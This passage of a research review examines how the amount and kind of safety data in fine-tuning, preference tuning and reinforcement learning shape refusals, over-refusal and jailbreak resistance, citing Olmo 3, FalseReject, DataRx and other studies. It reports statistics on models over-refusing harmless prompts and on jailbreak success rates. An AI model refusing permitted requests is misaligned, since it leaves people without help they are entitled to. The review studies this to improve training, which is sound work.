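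The choice of teacher can make a large difference on borderline requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, tested 29 models on about 1,100 harmless prompts that look harmful. R1 fully complied with 88 percent of them and flatly refused fewer than 1 percent. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than half. If Ettinger and colleagues had used one of those two models as the teacher, the same prompts could have produced far more refusals, even with every number in the recipe unchanged.

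But a teacher's safe behaviour reaches the data only if the prompts elicit it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also trained five base models on 12,000 examples from OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning problems with solutions by R1. The models responded safely to only 17 to 67 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. When the training data also included 1,300 borderline prompts with R1 responses, the range rose to 98 to 100 percent. R1 was the teacher both times, but the second set of responses came with detailed instructions on how to separate safe from unsafe readings of a request, so the improvement reflects those instructions as well as the prompts.

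On safety prompts in the Think DPO data, the model learns from whatever difference there is between the responses of Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B. If both help with a harmful request, the pair trains the model to prefer the more competent harmful answer. The larger model is far from a perfect guide, scoring 69.0 out of 100 on Ettinger and colleagues' safety tests when it reasons before answering. Their comparison of the two models covers reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following, where the larger model averages 83.2 and the smaller 35.1, but it does not cover safety. It is therefore unclear which model responds more safely to harmful requests, or by how much.

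Filtering did not resolve the uncertainty either, because Ettinger and colleagues applied their topic and identity filters only to the preferred responses, reasoning that a flawed rejected response can provide a useful contrast. The same uncertainty applies to prompts outside the safety category. WildChat and UltraFeedback, two general datasets, supply 73,479 of the 200,000 prompts, and any harmful requests among them produce the same kind of pairs.

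### Judges and the chat prompts in Olmo 3's RL

A judge model can bring safety preferences into a stage even when its instructions don't mention safety. For part of the Instruct DPO data, a GPT judge rated responses from a range of models, and the lowest-rated one became the rejected response. As with Tülu 3, how these pairs trained the model to respond to harmful requests therefore depended on how the judge rated refusals.

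In RL, the judge for general chat was Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning mode turned off. It scored the quality of each response from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer. In this mode, Qwen 3 32B scores 81.6 on the safety tests, compared with 69.0 with reasoning on. That doesn't prove that it also scores refusals higher when it acts as a judge. Researchers could test this without a training run by comparing the scores it gives to refusals and harmful answers to the same requests.

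The judge's preferences seem to affect the model's general behaviour. When Ettinger and colleagues used RL only on instructions with checkable constraints, the model's scores rose on a constraint test but fell on a chat test. With the full mix, which included the judge, the model improved on constraints and kept its chat scores. They credit the judge's reward with keeping the chat responses well formed. A similar influence on refusals is one possible reason Olmo 3.1's safety score rose during a longer RL run.

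The number of harmful requests that reached the judge depends on the chat prompts. The Think RL data include 7,129 prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT mix, and the Instruct RL data include 18,955. Safety prompts make up 11.8 percent of the Tülu 3 mix, so a random sample of 7,129 would contain about 840 of them. The actual number could be higher, because Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts focused on code and mathematics, or lower, because of another filter.

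For that filter, Ettinger and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 rewrite the Tülu 3 prompts for clarity and extract reference answers from the original responses. A Qwen 2.5 7B model trained on reasoning data then answered each prompt eight times. They measured the overlap between its answers and the reference with an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and dropped prompts whose average score was below 0.1 or above 0.8.

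Suppose the original response to a harmful prompt was a short refusal. If the Qwen model tried to help, its long answer would share few words with the reference, and the prompt could fall below the lower limit. If the model refused in similar words, the prompt would be more likely to stay. A surviving prompt would have a refusal as its reference answer, making it an unlabelled safety example. None of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe for the chat data specifically removes safety prompts. The data are public, so matching them against the Tülu 3 safety datasets could show how many survived, although an exact text search would miss some because of the rewriting by GPT-4.1.

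The remaining chat prompts include another 7,129 from WildChat in the Think data and 18,761 in the Instruct data. When a prompt has no clear correct answer, whether a refusal counts as a good response depends on the judge. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL, but the mixed version takes its chat data from the Think RL set, so it may still have had safety training despite skipping SFT and DPO.

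### Refusals in ordinary chat and tool data

Older chat datasets contain many refusals too, often because they include conversations with models that already had safety training. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 examples from public instruction and preference datasets. More than half, 4,894, came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. Another 1,315 came from OpenOrca, 884 from a set of shared ChatGPT conversations and 120 from Alpaca, an early instruction dataset.

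These numbers show that the refusals exist but not how common they are. The search started from a small set of known refusals, looked for similar text, checked the candidates with a language model, and repeated the process. It could easily miss refusals with unusual wording. Von Recum and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate would require several people to label a large random sample, and that some public datasets have had their refusals deliberately filtered out, so the rate in one dataset is a poor guide to the rate in another.

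Many refusals have nothing to do with safety. Von Recum and colleagues separate cases where a model should not do something, such as giving advice on shoplifting, from cases where it cannot, such as a text model asked for a picture. The two are often hard to tell apart because many responses decline without giving a reason. Four people independently sorted 501 refusals into 16 more detailed categories, and all four chose the same category for only 27 percent of them. The sample was deliberately weighted towards unusual cases, so agreement on typical refusals is probably higher.

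Olmo 3's tool-use data include examples where the assistant refuses because it lacks the right tool or enough information. For instance, an assistant that can only look up the weather should say so when a user asks it to book a flight. Ettinger and colleagues used language models to write about 200,000 simulated interactions in full, including the user's requests and the tools' outputs, and asked for a variety of situations that included these refusals. They classify the examples as tool use and don't report how many are refusals. Nobody has shown whether training on these refusals makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but removing a dataset labelled safety would leave them in the training data.

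In *Fixing It in Post*, a more recent audit, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) looked for unsafe content instead of refusals. They ran a moderation model over the Tülu 3 SFT mix and SmolTalk, a conversation-focused dataset of about a million examples. The model rated about 97 percent of Tülu 3 and 99 percent of SmolTalk as safe. The 3 percent of Tülu 3 not rated safe is far smaller than the share of the mix that is safety data, so counting unsafe content doesn't measure how much safety data a dataset contains.

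Djuhera and colleagues then built a smaller mix by selecting examples for quality and variety of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and advice. They did not use the safety ratings, which had little relation to quality. Such selection can unintentionally change the number of refusals, for instance if the quality rating favours long, detailed answers.

Automatic refusal counts also need checking. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects cultural knowledge, identified refusals by searching for common refusal phrases and then using a small judge model. Three people reviewed 500 of the responses that the judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27 percent contained a real answer, typically a heavily hedged rating on a scale. The error rate for ordinary chat data could be quite different, but a refusal count without a human check may be far too high.

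In preference data, the total number of refusals matters less than whether they are the preferred or the rejected responses. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a tool that groups prompts by topic and compares a base model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected responses. It splits the data in half and checks that each difference appears in both halves. This can show, before training, which topics DPO is likely to change the model on most, but someone still has to read the pairs to see whether the difference concerns safety.

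### A baseline that probably included safety data

Hidden safety data can distort an experiment that treats ordinary data as a safety-free baseline. This probably happened in *FalseReject*, where Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared models trained only on "utility" data with models that also trained on 1,300 FalseReject examples. They used base models to avoid built-in safety tuning. But for models that answer without long reasoning, the utility data was 12,000 pairs from the Tülu 3 SFT mix, which includes safety datasets, and the description of the experiment does not mention removing them.

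If the sample was random, it contained about 1,400 safety examples, slightly more than the 1,300 added in the experiment. The combined mix, counted as roughly 10 percent safety data, would then be about 20 percent. The results fit this explanation. Models trained only on the Tülu 3 sample responded safely to between 99 and 100 percent of AdvBench requests, far more than the same base models trained on OpenThoughts. The two datasets also differ in subject, length and teacher, so this isn't proof, but it seems unlikely that a sample with no safety content would make every model refuse so reliably.

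The measured effect of FalseReject depends on the baseline. For Llama 3 8B, adding it to the Tülu 3 sample left the AdvBench score at 100 percent and raised the share of harmless FalseReject prompts that got a useful response from 57 to 99 percent. Adding the reasoning version to OpenThoughts raised the AdvBench score from 17 to 100 percent, while useful responses to the harmless prompts rose only from 97 to 100 percent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that their data reduce over-refusal in ordinary models and improve safety in reasoning models. Another explanation is that the Tülu 3 sample already contained safety data and OpenThoughts did not.

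Repeating the Tülu 3 baseline without its three safety datasets would help separate the two explanations. That baseline might still contain safety content, since the mix also draws on WildChat, where ordinary conversations may include refusals.

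## Experiments that vary the share of safety data in supervised fine-tuning

A recipe describes one mix of data, so it can't show what would have happened with more or less safety data. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times and changing only the SFT mix. The results broadly indicate that a few hundred to a thousand well-chosen safety examples can make a model much safer. It is harder to tell whether the share or the number of examples matters, and most experiments stop before DPO and RL.

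### Early experiments with Llama models

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The safety prompts came from a collection of attempts to make a chatbot say something harmful, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of them refusals. The researchers trained three base models on each mix. One was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta.

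When fine-tuned without safety data, LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding just 100 safety examples lowered its harmfulness scores. Adding 500 to 1,000, or 2.4 to 4.8 percent of the mix, lowered them substantially without reducing scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000 examples, or 9.1 percent, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The mix had no borderline requests with helpful answers, which probably made this worse.

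Touvron and colleagues at Meta ran a much larger experiment for Llama 2 in 2023. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added between 0 and 100 percent of their roughly 100,000 safety examples, so safety data never made up more than about 10 percent of the total. As they added more safety data, the model handled risky prompts much better and its average helpfulness score stayed about the same, but false refusals became more common.

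Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 added that the right share depends on model size. The 8B model needed a higher share of safety data in SFT than the 70B model to reach similar safety, and the larger model was better at distinguishing adversarial requests from borderline ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) provide some independent support for the latter finding. They trained the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models on the same 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones. Both models complied with 2 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but the 8B model answered 39 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the 70B model answered 50 percent.

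### Share versus count

Bianchi and colleagues raised the safety share from 0.5 to 9.1 percent by increasing the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000, so either the share or the number could explain their results. Any experiment that changes the share must also change the number of safety examples or the number of other examples, and one that keeps the total fixed must change both.

These three invented mixes show why the difference matters:

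| Mix (invented) | Safety examples | General examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| B | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| C | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

Mixes A and B are both 5% safety data, so a training step that uses 100 examples includes five safety examples on average with either mix. But one pass through A takes 10 steps and shows the model 50 safety examples, while one pass through B takes 200 steps and shows it 1,000. If a model needs several hundred safety examples to learn to refuse a wide range of harmful requests, only B has enough.

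A developer could train on A for 20 passes to match the number of steps. The model would then see each of the 50 requests 20 times, and might memorise them without learning to refuse other harmful requests.

Mixes B and C have the same number of safety examples, but C has five times as many steps and averages only one safety example per step. If general data pull the model back towards answering everything, C will produce a less safe model than B; otherwise, the two models could be equally safe.

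Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, varied the number of safety examples without changing their share. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, then ran a second round of SFT on safety examples alone. When they increased the number of examples in that round from 600 to 1,800, unsafe responses to 2,000 test prompts fell from 55 (2.75 percent) to 14 (0.70 percent). The share can't explain this improvement, but longer training might, because tripling the examples also tripled the training steps.

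They also trained on equal numbers of harmful and borderline requests. With 1,000 of each, the unsafe rate was 1.55 percent, and with 1,400 of each it was 1.05 percent. Over-refusal also fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.6 percent. The two mixes have the same composition and different sizes, but the gap in the unsafe rate is only ten responses out of 2,000. Repeating one of the runs with another seed might produce a gap of that size.

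### The rest of the mix

The effect of a set of refusals also depends on the other data in the mix. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found this while training a small Brazilian Portuguese model, described in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. After ordinary SFT, the model refused only about 1 to 3 percent of harmful requests. They tried DPO without success and turned to a short second round of SFT for safety.

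In one experiment, researchers expanded an earlier version of the safety mix from 50 harmful seed prompts to 465, which produced 1,539 refusals, but kept the number of general examples at 200. General data fell from about 49 percent of the mix to 10.6 percent, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50 percent.

The next version used all 1,539 refusals but raised the number of general examples to 1,700, and over-refusal fell to 23.5 percent. This suggests that the number of refusals was not in itself the problem. Menezes and colleagues then added more examples of helpful answers, including some to people trying to help a friend in crisis, and over-refusal fell to 11.8 percent. This final version refused 97.2 percent of the 218 harmful requests in a larger test and 9.2 percent of 184 harmless ones.

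They followed this trial and error with six runs that varied the share of general data from 10 to 60 percent while keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples. Over-refusal fell from 32.4 percent in the first run to 5.9 percent at a general share of 50 percent, then rose to 11.8 percent at 60 percent. That rise was from two refusals to four on a test of 34 prompts, so it may well be noise. The model refused all 16 harmful test prompts when the general share was 30 percent or lower, and 14 or 15 of them when it was higher.

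The size of the mix changed along with the share of general data, although Menezes and colleagues describe this as isolating a single variable. With the number of safety examples fixed at 1,819, the mix grew from about 2,020 examples at 10 percent general data to about 4,550 at 60 percent. They made three passes through every mix, so the last run was more than twice as long as the first. The results are a good reason to add general data to a set of refusals, but they don't show whether over-refusal fell because refusals became a smaller share of the mix, because the model learned from the extra general examples, or because it trained for longer. Repeating the six runs with the same number of training steps would help rule out the last explanation.

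Li and colleagues tested the effect of adding borderline examples. Training on 1,000 harmful requests alone gave an unsafe rate of 1.0 percent and an over-refusal rate of 13.0 percent. Adding 600 borderline requests with helpful answers cut over-refusal to 3.2 percent but raised the unsafe rate to 1.9 percent. Increasing the harmful requests to 1,400 while keeping the 600 borderline ones lowered the unsafe rate to 1.15 percent and raised over-refusal to 5.0 percent. Within this range, a fairly small set of borderline examples prevented most of the over-refusal, with a modest increase in the unsafe rate.

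They saw a similar trade-off on public benchmarks when they fixed the total at 2,400 examples:

| Training set of 2,400 examples | Average unsafe rate | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half harmful, half borderline | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Borderline requests only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Both kinds of example usually count as safety data in training recipes, so all three sets have a safety share of 100 percent. Models with the same safety share can therefore behave very differently. The over-refusal figures are also far higher than in the smaller experiments because the benchmarks contain harder prompts, so whether some amount of safety data causes "little over-refusal" depends heavily on the test.

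### Training length

The stopping point of training can matter as much as the data mix. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five Arabic-capable models and tested them on 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. They measured refusals of both kinds of prompt, not the rate of unsafe responses. Human reviewers checked 44 responses that did not properly refuse a harmful prompt and judged 25 of them harmful.

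In one experiment, five models were trained only on refusals to see how quickly they would become overcautious. Three of them refused more than 95 percent of harmless prompts by step 10, after about 320 examples. The two Qwen models took longer, but refused more than 80 percent by step 30. At that point all five models refused practically every harmful prompt, but they were useless as assistants.

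Refusal-only training, though, briefly worked about as well as training on a mixed set. After 10 steps of refusal-only training, Qwen2.5 7B refused 92.0 percent of harmful prompts and 18.4 percent of harmless ones. The same model trained on a mix of 95 percent helpful examples and 5 percent refusals had rates of 92.0 and 18.8 percent. But after just five more steps, the refusal-only model refused 38.6 percent of harmless prompts. Helpful examples seem to be valuable partly because they slow the rise in refusals, which makes it easier to stop training at a good point.

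The mixed runs covered refusal shares from 5 to 30 percent. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts that it refused.

| Model | Before training | 5% refusals | 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 17.7 / 92.4 | 28.1 / 94.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 26.1 / 93.5 | 35.9 / 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.0 | 35.3 / 96.3 |
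| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.8 / 92.0 | 30.6 / 96.0 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 8.6 / 79.0 | 14.9 / 88.2 (25% refusals) |

For the first four models, a 5 percent share of refusals produced most of the gain on harmful prompts. Raising the share to 30 percent added only two to four points on harmful prompts but increased over-refusal by about 10 to 13 points. Fanar, by contrast, started with the highest over-refusal rate, and both mixes lowered it. With the 5 percent share, however, it refused only 79 percent of harmful prompts.

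These numbers don't isolate the effect of the share. Zbib and colleagues did not record how many examples each mix contained, and they acknowledge that their design does not separate the share from the amount of training. In their checkpoints for a mix with 30 percent refusals, ALLaM refused 39.9 percent of harmless prompts at step 50 and 19.5 percent at step 200. That drop of about 20 points, with no change in the mix, is nearly twice the difference between the 5 and 30 percent shares in the table. Over the same steps, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 35.1 to 42.4 percent, so longer training has no consistent effect that researchers could subtract.

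All five models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment and already refused between 70 and 86 percent of the harmful prompts. The 5 percent share therefore worked in addition to whatever safety training the original developers had done, and it may not be enough for a base model.

### Same amount, different examples

Safety data can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with three models that already had safety training. They trained each model separately on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, coding and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per run.

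They took these examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, and compared several ways of choosing them. Their own method uses the model's internal activity to find requests where the dataset's response is much closer to a refusal than the model's current response is. The table gives the unsafe rate, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

| Safety data added (1 per 100) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
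|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, longest responses | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Every row below the first has the same share and number of safety examples, yet Llama 3's unsafe rate ranges from 4.3 to 59.2 percent. The random BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe than using no safety data. One likely reason is that some of the "safe" responses in the dataset are not refusals. For example, the reference response to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food is a story about a friend who likes eating bugs, followed by the start of advice on how to do it. The original model refused the same request, so training on this example would teach it to be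 less safe.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of safety data while training a model on mathematics problems. With random BeaverTails examples, the unsafe rate rose as they added more. A small amount of Aegis data made the model much safer, but in some cases a larger amount made it less safe again. They suggest that the model may have fitted too closely to the narrow range of risks in the selected examples. They did not test this explanation, and ordinary variation between runs could also account for the result.

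They also found that a safety example helps more if it covers something the model hasn't learned yet. They split harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and gave every request the same one-sentence refusal as its training response. In all three models, training on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to a lower unsafe rate than training on those it had already refused. The effect of an example therefore depends on the model's earlier training, so a thousand refusals might greatly change a base model but barely change one that already refuses those requests.

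The wording of the safety responses can matter too. Kim and Kim kept their 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones, but removed the opening apology and refusal from each safety response, leaving only why the request is harmful. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 71 percent of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 39 percent. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on AdvBench and rose from 2 to 6 percent on a second test. Menezes and colleagues had to add a large amount of general data to get a similar reduction in over-refusal, though the models and tests were different.

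Kim and Kim also restored the opening refusal only in responses to requests containing a particular word. For "shoot", this changed about 51 of the 256 examples. The model's compliance with harmless prompts about shooting, such as a question about shooting photos, fell from 88 to 72 percent, while its compliance with harmless prompts containing "kill" hardly changed. Changing about 4 percent of the training mix was therefore enough to make the model comply less often with harmless prompts involving a single word, an effect that counting safety examples would not reveal.

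The grammar of the safety prompts can also matter. Bianchi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", did less to prevent harmful responses to instructions than fine-tuning on the same requests phrased as instructions.

### Saturation and credit for later stages

Saturation is the point after which more safety data hardly improves a safety score. Bianchi and colleagues got most of their improvement by adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples. In Li and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of examples from 600 to 1,000 lowered the unsafe rate from 2.75 to 1.0 percent, but another 800 lowered it only to 0.70 percent. The figures are similar, but they come from different models and tests, so 1,000 is not a general threshold.

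Adding safety data can keep reducing unsafe responses to jailbreaks after the gains on plain harmful requests have leveled off. Li and colleagues compared training on a random sample of 2,400 WildJailbreak examples with training on all 262,000, using the same number of passes over the data. On the plain requests in SALAD-Bench, a large safety test, the Llama model's unsafe rate was 5.9 percent with the sample and 5.7 percent with the full dataset. On the benchmark's jailbreaks, the rate fell from 33.1 to 14.9 percent, an improvement that a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed.

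A refusal rate that has levelled off in one language or style of writing may still have room to rise in another. Zbib and colleagues chose a version of Qwen2.5 7B that refused 92.4 percent of harmful prompts in a test that was mostly Modern Standard Arabic. On a separate set of prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals, the same version refused 43.3 percent. The automatic judge was less accurate on Arabizi, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

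Saturation can hide how much a later stage contributes to safety. If SFT brings a model's safety score to 99 out of 100, the checkpoint difference for DPO can be at most +1, even if the DPO data could have taught an untrained model to refuse almost everything. DPO's add-in effect might still be large, and so might its leave-out effect if ordinary data in the later stages would otherwise lower the score.

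Removing only part of the safety data can make SFT seem less important than it is. In Li and colleagues' experiment, cutting the safety examples from 1,800 to 1,000 raised the unsafe rate by only 0.3 points. This shows that 1,000 examples worked almost as well as 1,800, but not how the model would behave with none. The total effect of safety data in SFT can be very large, as it was for Manacá, which went from refusing almost no harmful requests to refusing nearly all of them.

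Applying these results to a full recipe requires knowing whether saturation depends on the share or the count of safety examples. The SFT mix for Olmo 3 Instruct has a safety share of 5.1 percent, close to the 4.8 percent in Bianchi and colleagues' mix with 1,000 safety examples. But it has 110,295 safety examples, about 110 times as many. If saturation depends on the count, Olmo 3 may be far beyond it, and a developer could remove most of the safety examples with little effect on how the model responds to plain harmful requests. If it depends on the share, removing most of them could make the model much less safe. None of these experiments used a mix of roughly two million examples, the size of Olmo 3's, so we can't tell from them which is right.

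### After the SFT checkpoint

Most of these runs end with SFT, so they measure the safety of an intermediate model. The researchers who also used DPO did not apply it to models trained on a range of SFT mixes. Zbib and colleagues, for example, applied DPO to one selected SFT checkpoint per model. This can show how DPO changes that checkpoint, but not whether a model with twice as much safety data in SFT would still be safer after DPO.

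Differences between SFT mixes could grow, shrink or reverse in later stages. Two models may both refuse 99 percent of harmful requests after SFT, but one may lose that behaviour much faster when it trains on mathematics or code. *DataRx* provides some evidence of this. Mistral had by far the weakest safety at the start, and it became substantially less safe after task training even at a low learning rate. At a higher learning rate, all three models generally lost more safety. More safety data in SFT might seem unnecessary at first and still protect the model later, though nobody has shown this for the mixes described here.

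Safety data in later stages could also make the amount in SFT matter less. If DPO and RL both train on harmful requests, a model with 500 safety examples in SFT might end up as safe as one with 5,000. Later stages can also correct over-refusal, so the SFT mix that leads to the best finished model might produce a model that seems too cautious, or not cautious enough, when SFT ends.

A developer could test how safety data in SFT interacts with safety data in later stages by training six models. They would start with three SFT mixes containing 0, 1,000 and 10,000 safety examples, keeping the general data and the number of training steps fixed. One copy of each resulting model would then go through DPO and RL with safety data, and another copy would go through the same stages without it. If the models with 1,000 and 10,000 examples ended up equally safe in both cases, the extra 9,000 would be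 redundant. If the model with 1,000 examples were less safe only when the later stages had no safety data, the extra SFT examples and the later safety data would be substitutes, and neither would deserve sole credit for the final safety score.

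## Experiments that vary safety content in preference data and reinforcement learning

Most of those SFT experiments stop before preference tuning and RL. Researchers have varied the safety content of these later stages less often, but their results suggest that the kind of data matters at least as much as the amount. A few thousand well-chosen preference pairs can make a model far more resistant to jailbreaks, while other sets of similar size do much less. It is harder to tell how much each stage contributes to a model's safety, because hardly any experiments compare including and omitting safety data in each stage separately.

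### Safety data in SFT, RL, both or neither

The most direct test concerns deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train its o-series reasoning models for safety. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety-relevant data. It then put the relevant safety policy into a model's instructions, collected the model's reasoning and answers to safety prompts, and removed the policy from the instructions. SFT on these examples taught the model the content of the policies and how to reason about them. Then, during RL, a reward model with access to the same policies scored the responses.

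The full paper on the method also reports an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute. The researchers trained versions with safety data in SFT only, in RL only, in both stages and in neither. The version with safety data in both stages did best on tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the version with none did worst, and the two versions with safety data in one stage fell in between.

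This ordering means that safety data in either stage helped, whether or not the other stage had any. The add-in and leave-out effects were therefore positive for both SFT and RL. The ordering doesn't reveal how large the effects were, or whether the two stages taught the model the same thing. Both rows of invented scores below fit it:

| Neither | SFT only | RL only | Both | RL's add-in effect | RL's leave-out effect |
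|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 90 | +40 | +10 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 90 | +10 | +40 |

In the first row, the stages largely duplicate each other, and dropping the safety data from RL would lower the score by only 10 points. In the second row, each stage does little without the other, and dropping that data would lower the score by 40 points. There is some reason to expect overlap in deliberative alignment, since the reward model that scored responses in RL had also filtered the SFT examples.

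The ablation has an unusually clean baseline because the starting model had trained without safety data. But it doesn't compare the same examples in both stages. The SFT examples contained reasoning that referred to the policies, while RL only scored what the model wrote. The ablation also used either all or none of the safety data in each stage, so it doesn't show what half would have done.

Other OpenAI experiments change several stages at once. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) compares models trained only on helpfulness data with models also trained on safety data from human annotators. For the second group, annotators rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and the developers trained the reward model on these ratings. They also used human-written ideal responses to the same prompts for SFT. Safety data made up about 3 percent of the SFT data and 1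 percent of the reward model's data. Because the SFT data and the reward model's data changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

The comparison in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* has a similar limitation. It uses two matched models, both trained with a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini. The model trained to give safe completions was more helpful than the other, safer on dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful applications, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. This is good evidence that the kind of safety training matters when the amount is fixed. However, the method changes both SFT and RL, so the comparison does not show which stage produced the improvement.

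### Amount and contrast in preference pairs

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment on the content of preference data in 2022. They trained preference models, which score responses as a reward model does, on comparisons about helpfulness, comparisons about harmlessness, or a mixture. Models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, usually favouring the wrong response. Models trained on a mixture learned to judge both. Leaving harmlessness comparisons out of a reward model's training data may therefore cause RL to reward harmful help, not just fail to discourage it.

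*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) varied both the number of preference pairs and the contrast within them. Every run applied DPO to the same released version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of responses with safety labels. One series of runs drew on the whole training set, and the other used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help under a jailbreak designed to suppress refusals.

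| Preference pairs | Original set | One safe and one unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (original) or 5,406 (filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Training on around 5,000 filtered pairs almost eliminated help with harmful requests, while training on nearly the same number of original pairs lowered it by only ten points. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same method. Each was done only once, but in the smaller settings that Guan and colleagues repeated with three seeds, the standard deviation for DPO was below one point, so the 25-point gap between the two runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

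Training on all 63,094 pairs also did worse than training on the 5,406 filtered pairs alone. It left the rate at 9.9 percent, even though it included the filtered pairs and took nearly 12 times as many steps. The other 57,688 pairs seem to have diluted the filtered ones or partly counteracted them. Counting pairs would therefore badly overstate the amount of effective safety training.

Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar. The same jailbreak succeeded 12.5 percent of the time after DPO on the full set and never after DPO on the filtered pairs, with over-refusal at about 9 percent in both cases. In the small Qwen model, however, over-refusal rose from 47.6 to 69.2 percent with the filtered pairs.

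Guan and colleagues also tested whether the effect of DPO survived later training. They took three models, each in versions with and without DPO, and trained them on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples. The table shows how often a role-play jailbreak succeeded, averaged over the three models.

| | Before ordinary SFT | After ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 41.1% | 73.5% |
| With DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% |
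| Difference | 38.4 points | 29.9 points |

Most of the effect of adding DPO remained after ordinary training, even though the final models were far less safe than they had been just after DPO. The models without DPO also became much less safe, and the difference between the two groups shrank by only 8.5 points. Without this control group, the rise from 2.7 to 43.6 percent would have suggested that ordinary training erased most of what DPO had taught.

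### Changing only the harmless examples

In safety training, the harmless examples can matter as much as the harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful requests fixed and varied the harmless data that accompanied them. They tested both SFT and RL, starting each time from the same "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refused anything.

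One harmless set was Alpaca, with about 22,000 examples. The other had 248 examples that Xue and colleagues made by removing the harmful intent from the harmful requests. For example, a request for help stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became a question about retrieving documents from one legally. The RL runs used a KL penalty and a rule-based reward that checked whether a response was harmful.

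| Training | Harmless data | Maths problems refused | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 16.8% | 83.4% |
| SFT | Alpaca | 95.8% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| SFT | Matched | 1.0% | 59.2% | 4.4% |
| RL | Alpaca | 0% | 98.5% | 2.8% |
| RL | Matched | 0% | 57.1% | 13.3% |

The last column averages three benchmarks. Xue and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and counted every response without one as a successful attack, so the average only approximates the rate of unsafe responses.

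The training method strongly affected how often the models refused ordinary prompts. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the SFT model refused nearly all of the grade-school maths problems, while the RL model refused none. This may be because RL learns from the model's own responses. If the model already answers a maths problem and gets a good score, RL has little to correct, and the KL penalty discourages other changes.

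On harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, the training method hardly mattered. Both Alpaca-trained models refused nearly all of these prompts, and both models with matched data refused a little under 60 percent. Taken alone, these results would suggest that over-refusal comes from the data, but the maths results would suggest that it comes from SFT. Matched data also made the models refuse fewer harmful prompts. This effect was larger under RL, where the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse rose from 2.8 to 13.3 percent.

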